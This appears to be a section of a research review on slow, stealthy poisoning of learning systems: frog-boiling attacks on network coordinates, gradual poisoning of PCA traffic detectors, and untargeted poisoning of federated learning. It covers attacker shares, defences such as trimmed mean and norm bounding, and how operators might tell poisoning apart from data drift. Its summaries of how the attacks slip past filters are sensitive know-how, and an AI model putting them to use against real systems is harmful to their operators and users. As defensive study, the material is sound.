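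### Frog-boiling on a real network

Some internet programs work better if they know how long a message takes to travel between two computers, but measuring every pair would take too long. A network coordinate system gives each computer a position in an imaginary space, where the distance between two positions predicts the delay. Each computer keeps adjusting its position, using the positions its neighbours report and the delays it measures. The file-sharing program Vuze used such a system.

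A neighbour that reports false positions can make other computers miscalculate their own. One defence, published in 2007, rejects reports that differ too much from recently accepted ones. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues got past it with false reports that each stayed within the limit. The first false report differed from the victim's position by a small step, 2 milliseconds in the main test. Each later report moved the false position another step towards a distant target, and the victim gradually followed. The filter added accepted reports to the history it used to judge later ones, so its baseline moved with the attack.

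The researchers ran their own copy of the software on PlanetLab, a research network of about 400 computers, instead of attacking Vuze's users. The median relative error of the predicted delays settled at about 0.1 before the attackers joined at the two-hour mark.

| Situation | Error at 500 minutes | Error at 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positions, no filter, 11% attackers | 0.23 | 0.20 |
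| Frog-boiling, filter on, 11% attackers | 0.25 | Above 0.5, even with 5% attackers |

The crude attack's effect levelled off, but the gradual attack kept making the predictions worse. It took four hours to have any effect with steps of 1 or 2 milliseconds, and two hours with steps of 5 or 10. (The paper's introduction gives an error of 0.28 after two hours with 5% attackers, which is hard to reconcile with this delay.) In a longer version of *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, the attack also defeated a filter that predicts each computer's next position and a system in which other computers confirm reported positions.

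These results are good evidence of update stealth on a real network, but they don't establish outcome stealth. The computers also measured real delays, so they could have detected that the predictions were getting worse. Chan-Tin and colleagues didn't test an alarm based on that comparison.

The attackers also had far more contact with their victims than a client in a large federation has with its server. Each computer kept a list of up to 32 neighbours and used it every ten seconds. If 10% of computers are malicious, the chance that at least one of 32 neighbours is malicious is $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%.

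### Slow poisoning of anomaly detectors

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector for Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector uses principal component analysis to learn the normal pattern of traffic from one week's data, then flags departures from it in the next week. An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic can first add smaller amounts along the same route, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

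Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of simulated floods. It missed 24% when the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links for one week. *ANTIDOTE*, the fuller study by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), reported a 28% miss rate for the same poisoning.

The slow version exploited the detector's weekly retraining. Each week the detector discarded any traffic it had flagged and learned from the rest, while the attacker raised the traffic slightly. With growth of 5% per week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, and with 15% it missed more than 70%.

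A one-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic to make the detector miss half the floods. The slow attack needed nearly as much, since growth of 5% per week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, but it avoided the sudden jump. At weekly growth rates of up to 5%, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15%, it rejected much more at first but learned to accept most of it within about a month.

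Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more robust detector, ANTIDOTE, which uses measures of spread that outliers can't easily distort. With growth of 2% per week, the original detector missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. Faster growth eventually made the attack less effective, because ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the added traffic. A robust method can therefore limit slow poisoning even if it retrains on recent data. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) suggest in *Can't Boil This Frog* that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems are harder to poison to begin with.

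Poisoning in the Abilene case caused the detector to miss a later flood, so ordinary performance figures gave little warning of the damage. When a federated model loses accuracy, by contrast, anyone with labelled test data can count its wrong answers. The Abilene results therefore show how retraining can absorb poison, but they are weaker evidence about whether an operator would overlook falling accuracy.

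### How many clients an attacker could control

In the laboratory studies, attackers usually controlled 10% to 30% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that this is unrealistic for federations of phones. They put the limit at about 0.01% of clients for an attacker who must break into devices to alter the updates they send, and about 0.1% for one who only feeds false data to otherwise normal clients. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements of real attacks.

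The argument is mainly that compromising enough devices would cost too much. In an app with a billion installations, 20% of clients would be 200 million devices. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at the paper's estimate of $25 each. The attacker would then have to modify the devices, keep the malicious software hidden and update it whenever the app changed. Someone with that much access could probably make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords.

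A small share weakens a stealthy attack more than proportionally. In the drift example, where each malicious client shifts its reports by one standard deviation, the excess loss grows with the square of the malicious share:

| Malicious share | Eventual excess loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 0.000005 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000005 |

Ordinary noise with 100 clients per round lowers accuracy by about 0.00025, so the attack's effect would be negligible at the two lowest shares of compromised clients. An attacker could compensate with larger shifts, but at a share of 0.01%, each compromised client would need a shift of 1,000 standard deviations to do as much damage as the original ten clients in 100.

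The server also rarely picks the same phone twice. If it picks 5,000 clients per round from a billion, each takes part about once in 200,000 rounds. If it picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness they found to this rare selection. It gives honest clients many rounds to repair any damage, although the malicious clients' average weight stays at 0.01%.

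### How much damage remained

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated these conditions with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 to 50 per round. With plain averaging, they report these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% malicious | Altered updates, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
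| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is "highly robust", which seems generous given accuracy losses of nine or ten points on two of the datasets. It also gives a second set of results for FEMNIST, with losses of about 2 points from altered updates and 5 from false data, and doesn't explain why the two sets differ.

The altered updates in these tests were so large that a simple check on their length would have caught them. When the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point at realistic shares of malicious clients. In most cases, the same was true when 1% of clients were malicious.

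The smallest shares of malicious clients are hard to interpret because the CIFAR-10 experiments had 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of 1,000 is a tenth of a client. The simulation presumably treated the share as the rate at which malicious clients appear, which isn't the same as simulating a fixed group that coordinates its updates over time.

In the most relevant test for slow poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest attack they had against each aggregation rule for 5,000 rounds. They made 0.1% of clients malicious, ten times the share they consider realistic for attacks that alter model updates. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and even rose. Under norm bounding, it fell by less than 5%.

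They treat this as reassuring, and it is for Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, but not for norm bounding, the defence they recommend as sufficient and computationally light. If the loss was close to 5 points and spread evenly, accuracy fell by about 0.001 points per round, far too slowly to detect by comparing successive rounds. A tenth as many malicious clients would presumably do much less damage.

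The test also predates PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues that keeps pushing the model in one fixed direction. Even the smaller test by Xie and colleagues used 60 fake clients among 1,260, or about 5%. It is therefore still unknown whether a constant direction would make much difference if attackers controlled only 0.1% or 0.01% of clients.

### Where larger shares are plausible

Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker adds fake clients to the federation instead of breaking into real phones, which could be much cheaper than buying or hacking devices if registration is easy. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already guard against fake clients, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it uses federated learning. The realistic share of malicious clients therefore depends on how well a provider verifies its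 clients, which is likely to vary between providers.

Federations of businesses are small, so a single compromised member can be a large share of the clients (10% in a federation of ten), and every member takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider it impractical to alter updates in this setting, because members are bound by contract and use professionally maintained software. They distinguish such an attack from an ordinary data breach, which they describe as short-lived and able to steal information but not change the infrastructure.

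This argument is about how likely a compromise is. They didn't test how much damage one would do, only the effect of false data from a small share of the members' own customers, which had no effect even under plain averaging. If a hospital or bank did send altered updates for months, the laboratory results with 10% or 20% malicious clients would be a reasonable guide to the damage.

### Semi-asynchronous training

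Most of the experiments so far assume that the server waits for every selected client before it updates the model. In semi-asynchronous training, the server updates the model at regular intervals using whatever client updates have arrived, so that slow devices don't hold up fast ones. Slow clients may then send updates based on an old version of the global model, so honest updates differ more from one another and a malicious one is harder to distinguish. Non-IID data have a similar effect.

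Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, tested an attack on this kind of training with 60 clients, 12 of them malicious. Unlike in most of the earlier studies, the model trained normally for 100 or 200 rounds before the 50-round attack, so the results show accuracy falling from a level the model had already reached. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points when clients had IID data. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign images.

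| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 58.8 | 56.7 | 23.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2 | 31.5 | 16.8 |
| Norm bounding | 12.7 | 15.4 | 23.2 |
| LFR (tests how updates affect performance on trusted data) | 47.8 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Sageflow (checks models' loss and confidence on trusted data) | 28.2 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Accuracy fell by about 8 to 78 points across all the defences and datasets, including non-IID data. Each figure is the best accuracy without an attack minus the final accuracy under attack, so ordinary fluctuation may account for a small part of it.

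The attack was stealthy only at the level of updates. LFR and Sageflow require the server to hold trusted data that resemble the clients' data. The server could also test the global model on these data, and an accuracy drop of 11 points or more would be obvious. Even if the smallest loss, 8.2 points, were spread evenly over the 50 rounds, the fixed-baseline CUSUM described earlier would, ignoring noise, raise an alarm in round 11, after a loss of about 1.8 points.

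The malicious clients also had disproportionate influence because they sent updates in every attacked round, while honest clients needed between one and six intervals to finish training. By a rough calculation, 38% of the updates in each attacked round were malicious. The study therefore shows that delays can help an attacker, but it doesn't answer the objection that attackers of large federations control far fewer clients.

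### Whether a decline would reach users

Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that in production systems the model a device uses for predictions is separate from the one it is training. Poisoning therefore harms users only when the operator releases the newly trained model. If the operator requires each new model to perform at least as well as the current one, users would see the product stop improving rather than get worse.

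In Google's production system, as described in 2019, the server stores the model after each round along with metrics that summarise reports from the devices. Automatic monitors raise an alert when the system's logged data deviate substantially from normal. Such monitors are better at detecting sudden failures than slow declines, particularly if the baseline for normal moves with recent data.

Releases can have the same problem. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.001 points per round, about the most that the 5,000-round test allows, and the operator releases a new model every 500 rounds. Each release is then half a point less accurate than the one before. An operator who tests on 1,000 examples could easily mistake that drop for noise and approve the release. After ten releases, accuracy would have fallen by 5 points.

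A large operator could prevent this fairly easily. If it tested both models on separate sets of 100,000 examples, a difference of half a percentage point would be nearly four times the standard error of the difference at 90% accuracy. It could also compare each candidate with both the latest release and one from a year earlier. Determining what caused a decline is harder than detecting it.

### Ordinary causes of the same curve

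Accuracy can also decline gradually without an attacker, and different tests help distinguish some of the causes. The typical patterns below follow from how each cause works, but a real decline may have several causes at once.

| Cause | Accuracy on an old, fixed test set | Accuracy on recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data change and the model lags behind | Steady | Falls |
| Users' data change and the model adapts | Falls | Steady |
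| The mix of clients changes | Often steady | Falls overall, but may be steady within each group |
| Faulty devices send biased updates | Falls | Falls |
| The operator adds more privacy noise | Falls and fluctuates | Falls and fluctuates |
| Slow untargeted poisoning | Falls | Falls |

A change in the mix of clients can cause a gradual decline in accuracy that looks like poisoning, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose accuracy is 92% for one group of users and 82% for another, and the first group makes up 80% of clients. Overall accuracy is 90%. If the two groups gradually become equal in size, it falls to 87%. An operator who tracked each group separately would see that accuracy hadn't changed for either one.

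Operators add random privacy noise to limit what the model reveals about individual clients. Unlike a slow attack, this noise has no constant direction. In the drift example, noise alone would need a standard deviation of about 1.4 in the average update, 14 times the ordinary level, to cause the same average loss as the ten malicious clients. The model would swing widely around its best position instead of settling to one side of it. However, the start of the loss curve could still look like poisoning, because the average loss would build up gradually, reaching nearly two-thirds of its final level about 50 rounds after the operator began adding noise.

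Faulty devices are the hardest case. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that, for detection, there is no difference between an untargeted attack and a system failure that corrupts updates. A faulty sensor that biases every update in the same direction would do what the attacker does in the drift example. Faults often affect one device model or software version, which may help tell the two apart, but an attacker could also compromise phones of a single type. In either case, the server's immediate response should be to limit or exclude the bad updates.

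Rubinstein and colleagues tried to test slow poisoning on six months of real traffic from the Abilene network, but the traffic changed so much that the original detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. They therefore tested the slow attack on artificial traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same, and warned that a detector can't easily tell harmless drift from poisoning.

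None of the studies discussed here gives error rates for distinguishing a slow attack on a federated model from these ordinary causes. An operator who mistakes poisoning for changing data may keep training on the attacker's updates. The opposite mistake may lead the operator to reject updates the model needs to adapt to the new data.
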